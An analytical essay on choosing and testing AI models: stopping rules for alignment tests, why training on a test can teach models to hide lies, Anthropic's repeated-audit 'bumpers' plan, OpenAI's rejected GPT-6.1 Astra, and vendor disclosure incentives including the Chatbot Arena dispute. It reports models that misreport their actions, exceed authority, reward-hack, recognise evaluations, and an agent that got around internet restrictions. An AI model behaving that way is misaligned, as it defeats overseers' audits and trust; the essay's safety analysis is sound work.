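The developer also needs to know when another run is worth its cost. Let B be the benefit of deploying an aligned model, H the harm from deploying a misaligned one, and c the cost of a run, including its test. Deploying nothing is worth zero. If a passing model has probability r of being aligned, deploying it is worth rB − (1 − r)H on average, so the developer should deploy it only if r is above H/(B + H).

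If a passing model meets that condition, another run is worth its cost when

paB − (1 − p)bH > c

With known rates, nothing in this inequality changes after a failure. The developer should either continue until a model passes or never start.

With a benefit of 100, a harm of 50 and the original test, a passing model is worth 25 on average, and each run brings an expected gain of 4.5 before costs. If a run costs 2, the developer spends 11.1 on average and is left with 13.9. With the higher pass mark, the developer is left with 30.9, even though finding a passing model takes almost 15 runs on average. If the harm is 100 or more, deploying a model that passes the original test brings no expected gain, so even free runs are worthless.

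Uncertainty about the method gives the developer a reason to give up. In the example with a good or poor method, the first run has an expected gain of 10.2 before costs. Each failure lowers both the chance that the next run will pass and the value of a model that does. After four failures the expected gain is 3.2, and after five it is 1.9, less than the cost of a run, which is 2. A developer who plans to deploy the first model that passes should therefore stop after five failures. If the developer knew that 16 per cent of runs produced aligned models, the average of the two possibilities, it should never give up.

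A developer that already uses a satisfactory model should be more cautious, because B is then only the new model's improvement over the current one. If a new model would be worth 100 on its own but only 10 more than the current one, and the harm is still 50, the developer should require an 83 per cent chance of alignment instead of 33 per cent.

Very large harms require a far better test. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit and one training run in ten produces an aligned model, the false pass rate must be below about one in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the developer would have to test about 30,000 independently produced misaligned models without a single false pass. Nobody is likely to do this, so the developer should deploy nothing unless it has safeguards beyond the test.

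### Keeping the test out of training

A developer could add the test to training, penalizing a model whenever it fails, rather than discarding models that fail. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is wise.

The argument against training a model that fails the test until it passes is that a misaligned model may need only a small change to pass. A model caught lying could become honest, or it could become slightly better at hiding its lies. Training makes many small changes in whichever direction improves the score, so it may well make the model better at hiding its lies before it makes the model honest. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10 per cent.

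Using a test only to discard finished models is called validation. Nothing then pushes a model towards passing, so a model that passes still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Similarly, an employer learns much more about which job applicants can do arithmetic from a surprise test than from one whose questions were handed out a week early.

Validation helps little if the test is weak or the training method is very poor. If one training run in a hundred produces an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

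Defenders of training on the test reply that it can change p as well as b. Written as odds, Bayes' rule is

odds(aligned given pass) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Training on the test probably lowers a/b, but the product can still rise if aligned models become common enough. This could happen if a model's aims form early in training, when it is too weak to fool the test, and then persist. If a model is trained on the test late in training, it might learn only to conceal its aims. This possibility matters most to a developer who can do only a few training runs, because validation may use up all of them before any model passes.

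Either argument can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned runs from 10 to 40 per cent but makes the test useless, so that aligned and misaligned models both pass 90 per cent of the time. The benefit is 100 and the harm is 50, as before. The table shows the average value of each approach, before subtracting the cost of the runs, for a developer who deploys the first model that passes.

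| Runs the developer can afford | Test used only for validation | Test used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 10.0 |

Training on the test is better if the developer can do only one or two runs. If each run costs 2, it is still better with up to four runs.

This advantage disappears when the harm is larger. Above a harm of 67, a model that trained on the test is no longer worth deploying, whereas a validated one is worth deploying until the harm reaches 100. The advantage also depends on training making aligned models much more common. If p stays at 10 per cent, deploying the trained model loses 35 on average, and the developer can't use the test to check whether p has risen, because the model has trained on it.

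A developer with two tests can train on one and save the other for validation. If training on the first raises p to 40 per cent and the second still has a false pass rate of 10 per cent, a model that passes the second has an 86 per cent chance of being aligned. The second test will probably lose some of its power, because methods of fooling one test may work on another. But the chance of alignment after a pass stays above 50 per cent as long as the second test's false pass rate is below 60 per cent.

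OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Other AI models wrote the test prompts, and half came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI later clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. It also warned that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

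Testing partly trained models can make validation cheaper. If the developer abandons failing runs a fifth of the way through, 5.6 runs cost about as much as 1.9 complete ones. But a model that passes may change its behaviour during the rest of training, so it needs another test at the end.

### How repairs fit a model to the test

When a model fails, most developers look for a cause, change the training data or the scoring, and try again, rather than train another model in exactly the same way. This is much slower than training on the test directly but can have the same effect, because the developer keeps the changes that lead to a pass, including any that only hide the problem.

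Suppose, as in the original example, that the first run has a 9 per cent chance of producing an aligned model that passes, a 9 per cent chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, and an 82 per cent chance of failing. The developer repairs the model after each failure until it passes. If repairs hide the problem twice as often as they cure it, the model that eventually passes has a 36 per cent chance of being aligned. If they cure it twice as often as they hide it, the chance is 64 per cent. Starting afresh with the same method gives 50 per cent, so repairing is better only if repairs cure the problem more often than they hide it.

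Later repairs may be more likely than earlier ones to hide a problem instead of fixing it. The developer will probably find simple causes first, such as a wrongly scored exercise, and be left with the causes it understands least. A model that has been fixed and one that has learned to hide the problem will both pass the old test, so the developer should look for the problem in a new way after each repair.

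A safety test may not be entirely separate from training, even if the developer never trains on it directly. Training text from the internet may describe similar tests, and people who rate a model's answers tend to reward answers that seem honest. Training may therefore have prepared the model for the test before the developer first runs it.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic has proposed a safety strategy built on repeated repairs. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, compares its safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The procedure is roughly as follows:

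1. Start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, identify the approximate cause.
4. Go back as far as necessary in the fine-tuning and try again with a change that addresses the cause.
5. Repeat until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans.
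6. Deploy the model with monitoring, and return to step 3 if serious warning signs appear.

The strategy assumes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of repairs, and that a model without them is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of either. As an early example, it cites partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 that showed signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work properly) on coding tasks. Changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed this. The example is evidence that developers can detect problems, but weaker evidence that they can fix them.

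No single audit method is reliable enough, so the proposal calls for around half a dozen, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. If six independent methods each missed 10 per cent of misaligned models, only one misaligned model in a million would get past all six. That figure depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If 5 per cent of misaligned models have some feature that hides them from every method, at least 5 per cent will get through however many methods the developer adds.

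Anthropic recognises that each repair puts some selection pressure on the audits. It thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the audits much. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of repairs could produce a model that evades them.

If this strategy took thousands of attempts, it would require extraordinarily good audits. If only one run in a thousand passed and repairs did not improve the odds, a passing model would have a 90 per cent chance of being aligned only if the audit wrongly passed no more than about one misaligned model in 10,000. The strategy is much more plausible if a few repairs are enough, as Anthropic expects.

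Researchers can estimate the false pass rate by deliberately building misaligned models. Anthropic suggests that researchers who know all the audit methods should try to build a misaligned model that evades every one. If they succeed, the audits need improvement, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because models can be misaligned in many other ways. Anthropic also expects the strategy to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since such models may evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of.

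### OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a major developer rejecting a model on safety grounds. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model exceeded its authority, misreported its actions, and sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

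The model was also less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. Fixing a model's tendency to slack off may therefore make it more likely to exceed those limits.

A developer's newer models are not always better aligned than its older ones. GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could keep offering Astra, so rejecting GPT-6.1 meant giving up only the newer model's improvements over Astra. This made it easier to hold to a high standard.

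The rejection is also some evidence that OpenAI's tests work, since a test that passed nearly every model would probably have passed GPT-6.1. But it is weak evidence about whether the tests would catch a model that hid its faults more skilfully.

A misaligned model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

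The cost of each run in the stopping rule should include the expected harm from such incidents. For example, if nine runs in ten are misaligned and each of those has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100 during training, this adds 0.9 to the cost of every run. OpenAI already required models to pass alignment evaluations before using them internally. After the incident, it paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

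OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of Jain's reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1, so OpenAI seems to have accepted a related, though perhaps milder, fault in the next model.

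GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The size of that effect is unknown, but if better recognition of tests raised the false pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 in the original example, the chance that a passing model is aligned would drop from 50 to 33 per cent.

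## Candidates who decide what to reveal

A buyer testing vendors' models needs the vendors' cooperation, whereas a developer can examine its own training runs as closely as it likes. Each vendor has to prepare its model for the trial, pay engineers to support it and decide which results to hand over. Vendors do this to win the contract, so the buyer's stopping rule affects whether they take part and how much they reveal.

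### Why early candidates may stay away

Under the secretary rule, the selector declines the first 37 per cent of candidates however good they are. A vendor among them cannot win, so it has no reason to pay for a trial. But if those vendors stay away, the selector has nothing to compare later candidates with.

Li and Toda (2024), in *Incentivizing Hidden Types in Secretary Problem*, solve a version in which each candidate pays to be tested. The cost, c, is a share of what being chosen is worth to the candidate. If c is 0.1, a vendor that would earn $1 million from the contract spends $100,000 on the trial. Each candidate knows its own quality and decides whether to take part after the selector shows it all the earlier results. The selector commits in advance to a probability of accepting each candidate.

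A candidate gains by taking part only if its chance of acceptance is at least c. In the best equilibrium, the selector therefore accepts a record (a candidate that beats everyone before it) with probability c before a cutoff, and always accepts one from the cutoff on. The cutoff is the same as in the ordinary secretary rule, so with ten candidates it is the fourth. Only candidates that would be records take part, and the selector loses no information because it can infer that any candidate that stays away is not the best so far.

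The selector pays for this by sometimes accepting an early candidate it would rather decline. To find the chance of success with n candidates, let S(i) be the chance once the selector has declined candidate i. Candidate i is the best of all with probability 1/n and a record with probability 1/i, so before the cutoff

S(i − 1) = c/n + (1 − c/i) × S(i)

With ten candidates, S(3) is 0.399, as under the ordinary rule. If c is 0.1, working backwards gives 0.395, then 0.386, then 0.357, which is the chance of success for the whole search. The selector accepts one of the first three candidates 17 per cent of the time. The chance of success drops to 0.282 if c is 0.3 and to 0.218 if c is 0.5.

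The loss grows with the number of candidates. The chance of getting past the first m candidates without accepting any is (1 − c)(1 − c/2)…(1 − c/m), which shrinks in proportion to m to the power −c. Li and Toda prove that the chance of success with n candidates falls at the same rate, as n to the power −c. If c is 0.1, the chance of success is about 27 per cent with a hundred candidates, 21 per cent with a thousand and 11 per cent with a million, whereas under the ordinary secretary rule it stays at 37 per cent. A buyer with ten vendors loses only about four percentage points.

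A buyer could avoid even that loss by reimbursing early vendors whose models turn out to be records. The first three candidates include 1.83 records on average, so if the cost is 0.1 times the contract's value to a vendor, the buyer would pay out an average of 0.183 times that value. Reimbursement raises the chance of success from 0.357 to 0.399. If only the best model is useful, reimbursement is worthwhile when that model is worth more than about 4.4 times as much to the buyer as the contract is to a vendor.

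The equilibrium depends on the selector being committed to its promise. When the first candidate takes part, accepting it succeeds 10 per cent of the time and continuing succeeds 38.6 per cent of the time, so the selector is tempted to break the promise. If candidates expect that, almost all of them stay away. Suppose the first seven of ten have stayed away and the eighth takes part. The eighth has a 10 per cent chance of being the best of all ten, but declining it and then accepting the first later candidate that beats it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. The selector would decline the eighth candidate, so that candidate stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone before it. That leaves only the last two candidates, and the selector succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the same as if it picked at random.

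A public draw would let vendors check that the selector had kept its promise, though few buyers would want to award a contract by lottery. The rule may also no longer be the best one if costs differ between vendors. In Li and Toda's example, the first candidate's cost equals the full value of being chosen. It would take part only if the selector were certain to accept it, so the selector does better to ignore it.

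### Giving every position the same chance

Vendors that can choose when to be tested will also avoid positions that are unlikely to be selected. With ten candidates, the secretary rule selects the fourth 25 per cent of the time and the tenth only 3 per cent. If the strongest vendors all try for fourth place, the order is no longer random and the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

In *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming*, Buchbinder, Jain and Singh find the best rule that gives every position the same chance of selection. In a large field, it chooses the best candidate with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the secretary rule. With ten candidates, the figures are 33.1 and 39.9 per cent respectively. The equal-chance rule then gives each position a one-in-13 chance of selection and selects nobody 23 per cent of the time.

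Under this rule, the selector accepts a record in first position with probability 1/13, and the probability rises with each position until it reaches 1 in the seventh. To keep the last positions attractive, the selector must sometimes accept a candidate that is worse than an earlier one. For example, the selector always accepts the tenth candidate if that candidate is among the best two so far, and accepts it half the time if it is third. A selector that accepts only records succeeds just 25 per cent of the time in a large field, as does one that must always choose somebody.

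A buyer who can set the order by drawing lots does not need the equal-chance rule. Under that rule, the first of ten candidates would pay up to a thirteenth of the contract's value to take part. At that cost, Li and Toda's rule succeeds 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for the equal-chance rule.

Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) point out in *Arrival-Time Incentive Compatibility in Random Order Online Bipartite Matching* that giving each position in the testing order an equal chance of winning still leaves vendors a reason to change their position if they know how good their models are. In the example with ten candidates, a vendor with the best model has an 8 per cent chance of winning if the selector tests it first and a 54 per cent chance if it is tested seventh. Chakraborty and Gupta believe that no rule can remove this incentive and still keep a success rate that holds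 up when there are many candidates.

Recall is a better remedy where the buyer can get it, because the buyer can then choose an early candidate at the end. Even uncertain recall helps. Buchbinder and colleagues show that if the buyer can go back to the best candidate at the end with probability q, the chance of success in a large field rises to e^(−(1 − q)). For q = 0.5 that is 61 per cent, compared with 37 per cent without recall.

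### Hiding how good a candidate is

A vendor that takes part still has to decide what evidence to provide. In the earlier example with recall, candidates had values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each evaluation cost 0.02. When evaluations revealed exact values, the best threshold and the net payoff were both 0.80.

Suppose each vendor supplies only a pass-or-fail certificate. The vendor chooses the pass mark before it knows its model's value and reports the result truthfully, and the selector knows the mark. The selector can then value a certified model only at the average value of all models that would pass.

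A vendor facing a threshold of 0.8 wants the lowest pass mark at which passing models are still worth 0.8 on average. With a pass mark of t, that average is (t + 1)/2, so the vendor sets t at 0.6. Every model from 0.6 to 1 then gets the same certificate, and the vendor's chance of acceptance doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. The selector needs 2.5 evaluations on average instead of five and saves 0.05 in evaluation costs, but the accepted model is worth 0.8 on average instead of 0.9. The selector's net payoff falls to 0.75.

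The selector can respond by announcing a higher threshold. Against a threshold of T, vendors set the pass mark at 2T − 1, so a model passes with probability 2(1 − T) and the selector's net payoff is

T − 0.02/(2(1 − T)) = T − 0.01/(1 − T)

The net payoff is highest when (1 − T)² = 0.01, or T = 0.9. Vendors then pool the values from 0.8 to 1, so the selector accepts exactly the models it would have accepted with full information, and the net payoff is again 0.80.

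The threshold of 0.9 is hard to enforce because the selector has to turn down models it would like to keep. Suppose one vendor lowers its pass mark to 0.7. Its certified models are worth 0.85 on average, while continuing the search is worth only 0.80, so the selector gains 0.05 by making an exception. Once vendors expect exceptions, the threshold no longer deters them from lowering their pass marks.

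If the selector can't commit to a threshold in advance, it accepts any model whose expected value is at least what it expects from searching further. When vendors certify every model above 0.6, further search is worth 0.75. Vendors can then lower the pass mark to 0.5, because models above that mark are worth 0.75 on average. This reduces the value of further search to 0.71, so vendors can lower the mark again. The selector's threshold keeps falling until it is below 0.5, the average value of all models, and a vendor can then win by revealing nothing. The selector inspects one vendor, learns nothing and accepts a model worth 0.5 on average, for a net payoff of 0.48 after subtracting 0.02 for the inspection. The vendor has no reason to reveal more because it is already sure to win, and the selector has no reason to keep searching because the next vendor would also reveal nothing.

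| Evidence and threshold | Values accepted | Average value | Average evaluations | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, threshold 0.8 | 0.8 and above | 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Chosen pass mark, threshold 0.8 | 0.6 and above | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Chosen pass mark, commitment to 0.9 | 0.8 and above | 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Chosen evidence, no commitment | All | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |

Economists call the last outcome the informational Diamond paradox. In Peter Diamond's 1971 model of prices, shoppers who have already made the trip to a shop will accept a price slightly higher than they expected, so every shop raises its price until it reaches the monopoly level. *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox* (2020) applies the idea to information and refers to car buyers' stories of dealers who refused them a test drive.

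Hwang and Hwang (2025) explain in *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* that the paradox arises when all buyers have the same search cost and see a vendor's disclosure policy only when they inspect its model. Real vendors sell to many buyers, some of whom have much lower search costs than others. Hwang and Hwang show that if these costs range down to zero, vendors may fully reveal values below some level and pool only those above it.

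With very many vendors and buyers' costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.04, the condition for the most informative equilibrium is (1 − a)²/2 = 0.04, where a is the value at which pooling starts. Vendors then reveal every value below about 0.72, and a buyer whose cost is 0.02 nets 0.79. Revealing nothing is also an equilibrium, and it is the only outcome if even the lowest-cost buyer has a positive cost. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) similarly finds that vendors reveal some information if the market includes selective buyers, for whom search is frictionless.

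### Setting a threshold without recall

A selector who cannot return to earlier candidates faces the same pooling. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024) study it in *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling*, using the prophet inequality setting, where candidates' values are independent and their distributions are known. The selector announces a threshold T, each candidate chooses what evidence to provide, and the selector accepts the first candidate whose expected value, given the evidence, is at least T.

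A candidate whose average value is already T or more does best to reveal nothing. Any other candidate reveals only whether its value X is above a cutoff t, chosen so that

E[X | X ≥ t] = T

The left side is the average of all values above the cutoff. In the uniform example, this equation gave the pass mark of 0.6.

The averages below come from a direct calculation for ten candidates whose values are evenly spread from 0 to 100. Evaluations are free. The selector chooses nobody if no candidate reaches the threshold, because a tenth candidate who was sure to be chosen in that case would have no reason to reveal anything.

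| Announced threshold | Average if candidates reveal exact values | Average if candidates pool |
|---|---|---|
| 45.5 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| 64.2 | 81.1 | 64.2 |
| 72 | 82.8 | 72.0 |
| 80 | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| 86 | 72.4 | 82.8 |
| 90.9 | 58.7 | 78.7 |

The best result is the same in both columns, but pooling moves the best threshold from 72 to 86, the average of all values above 72. More generally, if candidates share one distribution, the selector should choose the lowest value it wants to accept, then announce the average of all values above it. A selector who doesn't know whether candidates will pool can announce 80, which does reasonably well either way.

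The first row uses the earlier threshold for honest candidates, half the expected value of the best one. Here it is below 50, so every candidate can win by revealing nothing. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any distributions, this threshold still guarantees (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32 per cent, of the prophet's average when candidates choose what to reveal. They also show that no other threshold in the usual range, which guarantees half the prophet's average with honest candidates, guarantees more with strategic ones.

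The guarantee is weaker when candidates differ, because the same threshold leads them to use different cutoffs. At a threshold of 60, a vendor whose values are evenly spread from 0 to 100 pools everything above 20. A vendor whose average is 65 reveals nothing, and the selector accepts its model however bad it is.

If all candidates share one distribution, a single threshold guarantees half the prophet's average whether or not they are strategic. Tang and colleagues set this threshold, T, equal to the sum, over all candidates, of the expected excess above T, which is 64.2 in the example. No fixed threshold can guarantee more than half in both settings. A selector who is sure that the candidates are strategic can guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the prophet's average, but may get less than half if they are honest.

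The guarantee of half also holds for some candidates whose values follow different log-concave distributions, a family that includes the uniform and the normal. The values must lie between 0 and 1, and high values must not be too rare. If each density is at least α at the top of the range and its slope there is no steeper than −β, the guarantee requires at least 1 + β/α² candidates. For example, a density that falls in a straight line from 1.5 to 0.5 has α = 0.5 and β = 1, so five candidates are enough. The selector can use any threshold between the mean and the median of the best candidate's value. These thresholds are high. In the table's example they run from 90.9 to 93.3, and a selector who announces 90.9 to honest candidates does much worse than one who announces 72.

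Tang and colleagues leave open whether a selector who changes the threshold from one candidate to the next can get half for arbitrary distributions. Their preliminary results suggest that such a selector can get more than 32 per cent.

### When the selector can see disclosure policies in advance

A vendor has a reason to be open if the buyer knows how much each inspection will reveal before choosing whom to inspect first. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box*. In their model, several candidates with the same distribution and evaluation cost each commit to a disclosure policy. The selector sees all the policies and then follows Weitzman's rule, starting with the candidate that has the highest reservation value.

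A candidate's reservation value depends on what the selector expects to learn from evaluating it. In the uniform example, the reservation value is 0.8 for a candidate that reveals its exact value and 0.48, the average value minus the evaluation cost, for one that reveals nothing. A more informative policy never lowers the reservation value, so revealing more can move a candidate earlier in the evaluation order.

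Suppose nine of ten candidates reveal everything and the tenth pools its values from 0.6 to 1. An inspection of the tenth will show a value of 0.8 with probability 0.4, so its reservation value σ solves 0.4 × (0.8 − σ) = 0.02, which gives 0.75. The selector inspects it last, and only if none of the other nine is worth more than 0.75. That happens 7.5 per cent of the time, and the inspection then shows 0.8 in 40 per cent of those cases. The tenth candidate therefore wins about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it had also revealed everything.

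In this example, the equilibrium is what Ding and colleagues call essentially full information. Each candidate reveals its exact value whenever that is below 0.8. It can conceal differences above 0.8, because the selector would stop and accept it anyway. Ding and colleagues show that the selector then does as well as with completely open candidates. With n candidates, its net payoff is

0.8 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

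This is 0.629 for two candidates and 0.792 for ten. If the selector saw policies only on inspection, it would be 0.48 for any number of candidates.

It is an equilibrium for candidates to reveal essentially everything about their value if H(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is convex up to the reservation value, where n is the number of candidates and H(x) is the probability that a candidate is worth at most x. Roughly, this means that each equal step up in a candidate's apparent value raises its chance of beating the others by at least as much as the step before. A candidate then gains by revealing its value, because winning more often when it is good outweighs losing more often when it is poor. Adding competitors makes the curve more convex, so for any distribution of values, candidates reveal essentially everything once there are enough of them.

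A higher evaluation cost also makes this equilibrium more likely, because it lowers the reservation value, so the condition has to hold over a shorter range. For two candidates whose values follow a bell curve, the cost has to be high enough to bring the reservation value down to the average. Within this equilibrium, however, the selector's payoff falls as the cost rises.

The outcome can be unstable when there are few candidates and many of them are poor. Ding and colleagues give an example with two candidates and an average value of only 0.23. Only one policy could be an equilibrium if both candidates used it, and each would then win half the time. But either could raise its chance of winning to 65 per cent by revealing nothing, so no equilibrium exists in which both use the same fixed policy.

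More information from any candidate never makes the selector worse off, as long as the selector knows the policies and searches in the best order. When a generally poor candidate reveals more, the selector may inspect it before better ones and run extra evaluations, but Ding and colleagues prove that the benefit of the information always at least offsets this.

Whether buyers can see disclosure policies before inspecting candidates matters most when evaluation costs are small. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018), which also studies Weitzman's search with candidates that choose what to disclose, finds that when policies are visible in advance, a slight search cost leads candidates to provide as much information as they would under perfect competition. If policies are visible only on inspection, a slight cost that all buyers share eliminates disclosure. Hwang and Hwang point out that publishing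 the policies doesn't help if buyers still meet vendors in random order.

### How well the models fit AI procurement

The theoretical models fit procurement best where vendors choose their own evaluations. A vendor decides which benchmarks to run, how to set them up and how much detail to publish, and it can report that a model "meets" a standard without saying by how much. Buyers spend staff time on each vendor and usually decide with incomplete evidence. They can read vendors' documentation before starting any trial and reward openness by testing the best-documented models first. This works only if they judge the documentation by how much it would reveal about a bad model as well as a good one.

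Other assumptions are less realistic. The models of disclosure require a vendor to choose its evidence before it knows the result, but a real vendor can run a test first and then decide whether to publish. If buyers do not know that the vendor ran the test, they cannot treat a missing result as a bad one, and the vendor can hide a failure. Buyers may also not know how a vendor chose its pass mark. A buyer who assumes that every certified model in the uniform example is worth at least 0.8, when 0.8 is only the average, will be disappointed half the time.

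That difference matters more for safety than for average performance. If a vendor pools values from 0.6 to 1, the buyer gets a model worth 0.8 on average but cannot tell whether that model is worth only 0.6. A buyer worried about rare failures should therefore ask for the detailed results even when the average is acceptable.

Independent testing departs furthest from the theoretical models because the vendor no longer chooses the evidence. In the uniform example, a buyer who runs their own exact test at a cost of k per model nets 1 − √(2k). This is better than the 0.75 from relying on vendors' certificates at a threshold of 0.8 if k is less than about 0.031. A buyer who can neither commit to a threshold nor see vendors' policies in advance would net 0.48 without independent tests, so for that buyer the tests are worth buying at up to 0.135 per model, nearly seven times the cost of an ordinary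 inspection.

A buyer's own tests rarely give exact results, and the buyer may depend on the vendor for access to the model. A vendor can regain some control over what the buyer learns by limiting the length of a trial or the number of queries. A buyer that can commit to its rules can counter this by stating the access it needs before the competition starts and excluding any vendor that refuses.

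## Suppliers who choose what to submit

A vendor can mislead a buyer with an accurately reported score if it tested 20 versions of a model and reported only the best result, which is partly luck. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the winner's curse makes the best of 20 equally good versions look, on average, 3.7 points better than it is.

Suppose vendor A has a model with a true accuracy of 81 per cent and tests it once. Vendor B tests 20 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and publishes the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, B's published score will be higher than A's in 89 per cent of cases. If B had tested only one variant, its score would be higher in 36 per cent of cases.

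A buyer who knew that B had tried 20 variants could subtract 3.7 points from its score, and B would then come out ahead only a third of the time. A buyer who doesn't know how many variants were tried cannot make this correction, because a score of 84 looks the same whether it is a vendor's only result or the best of 20. Asking vendors helps only if the buyer can check their answers, since every vendor gains by saying "one". Subtracting 3.7 points from every score would unfairly penalize a vendor that tested only one model, and that vendor would do better next time by testing 20.

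If variants differ in true accuracy, the top scorer's lead is partly real. When their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 scores 4.2 points above the average, but only 0.8 points of that lead are real. On a more precise test, with a standard error of half a point, the winner scores 2.1 points above the average, and 1.7 of those points are real. Trying many variants can therefore benefit the buyer too, if the tests are precise.

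### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

It then converts the strengths into scores. This works even if some models are never compared directly, but it assumes that nobody has selected which results to count.

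In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that large AI companies violated this assumption by testing many variants privately and publishing only the one they preferred. The researchers drew on 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. They attributed ten to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

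Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so these counts are approximate. Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, but the paper reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is inconsistent.

Their experiment on the site itself is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

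The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. At the same precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

Submitting more variants also gives a company more of the prompts that users type, which it can use for training. When the researchers went from one variant to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They also trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly, so the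 training seems to have improved its answers to Arena-style prompts without making it more capable in general.

Singh and colleagues recommend five changes:

1. Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.
2. Limit how many private variants a provider can test, for example to three at a time.
3. Retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. (Anyone can download an open-weight model.)
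4. Choose which models to show users by how uncertain their scores are, instead of favouring large companies' models.
5. List every model that the site has retired.

The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they had published their rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. They also said that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

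Luck alone could plausibly produce that figure. On the usual scale for such scores, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. For evenly matched models, this gives a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. New votes shrink the gain, but if the site keeps counting the original 3,000, an 11-point gain is still 6.6 points after another 2,000. LMArena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its provider had tested more than ten variants at once.

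Some of the disagreements are about facts. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of site activity, not 8.8 per cent. Most of the difference arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper's estimates are 8.9 per cent for those and 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, or 38.6 per cent together.

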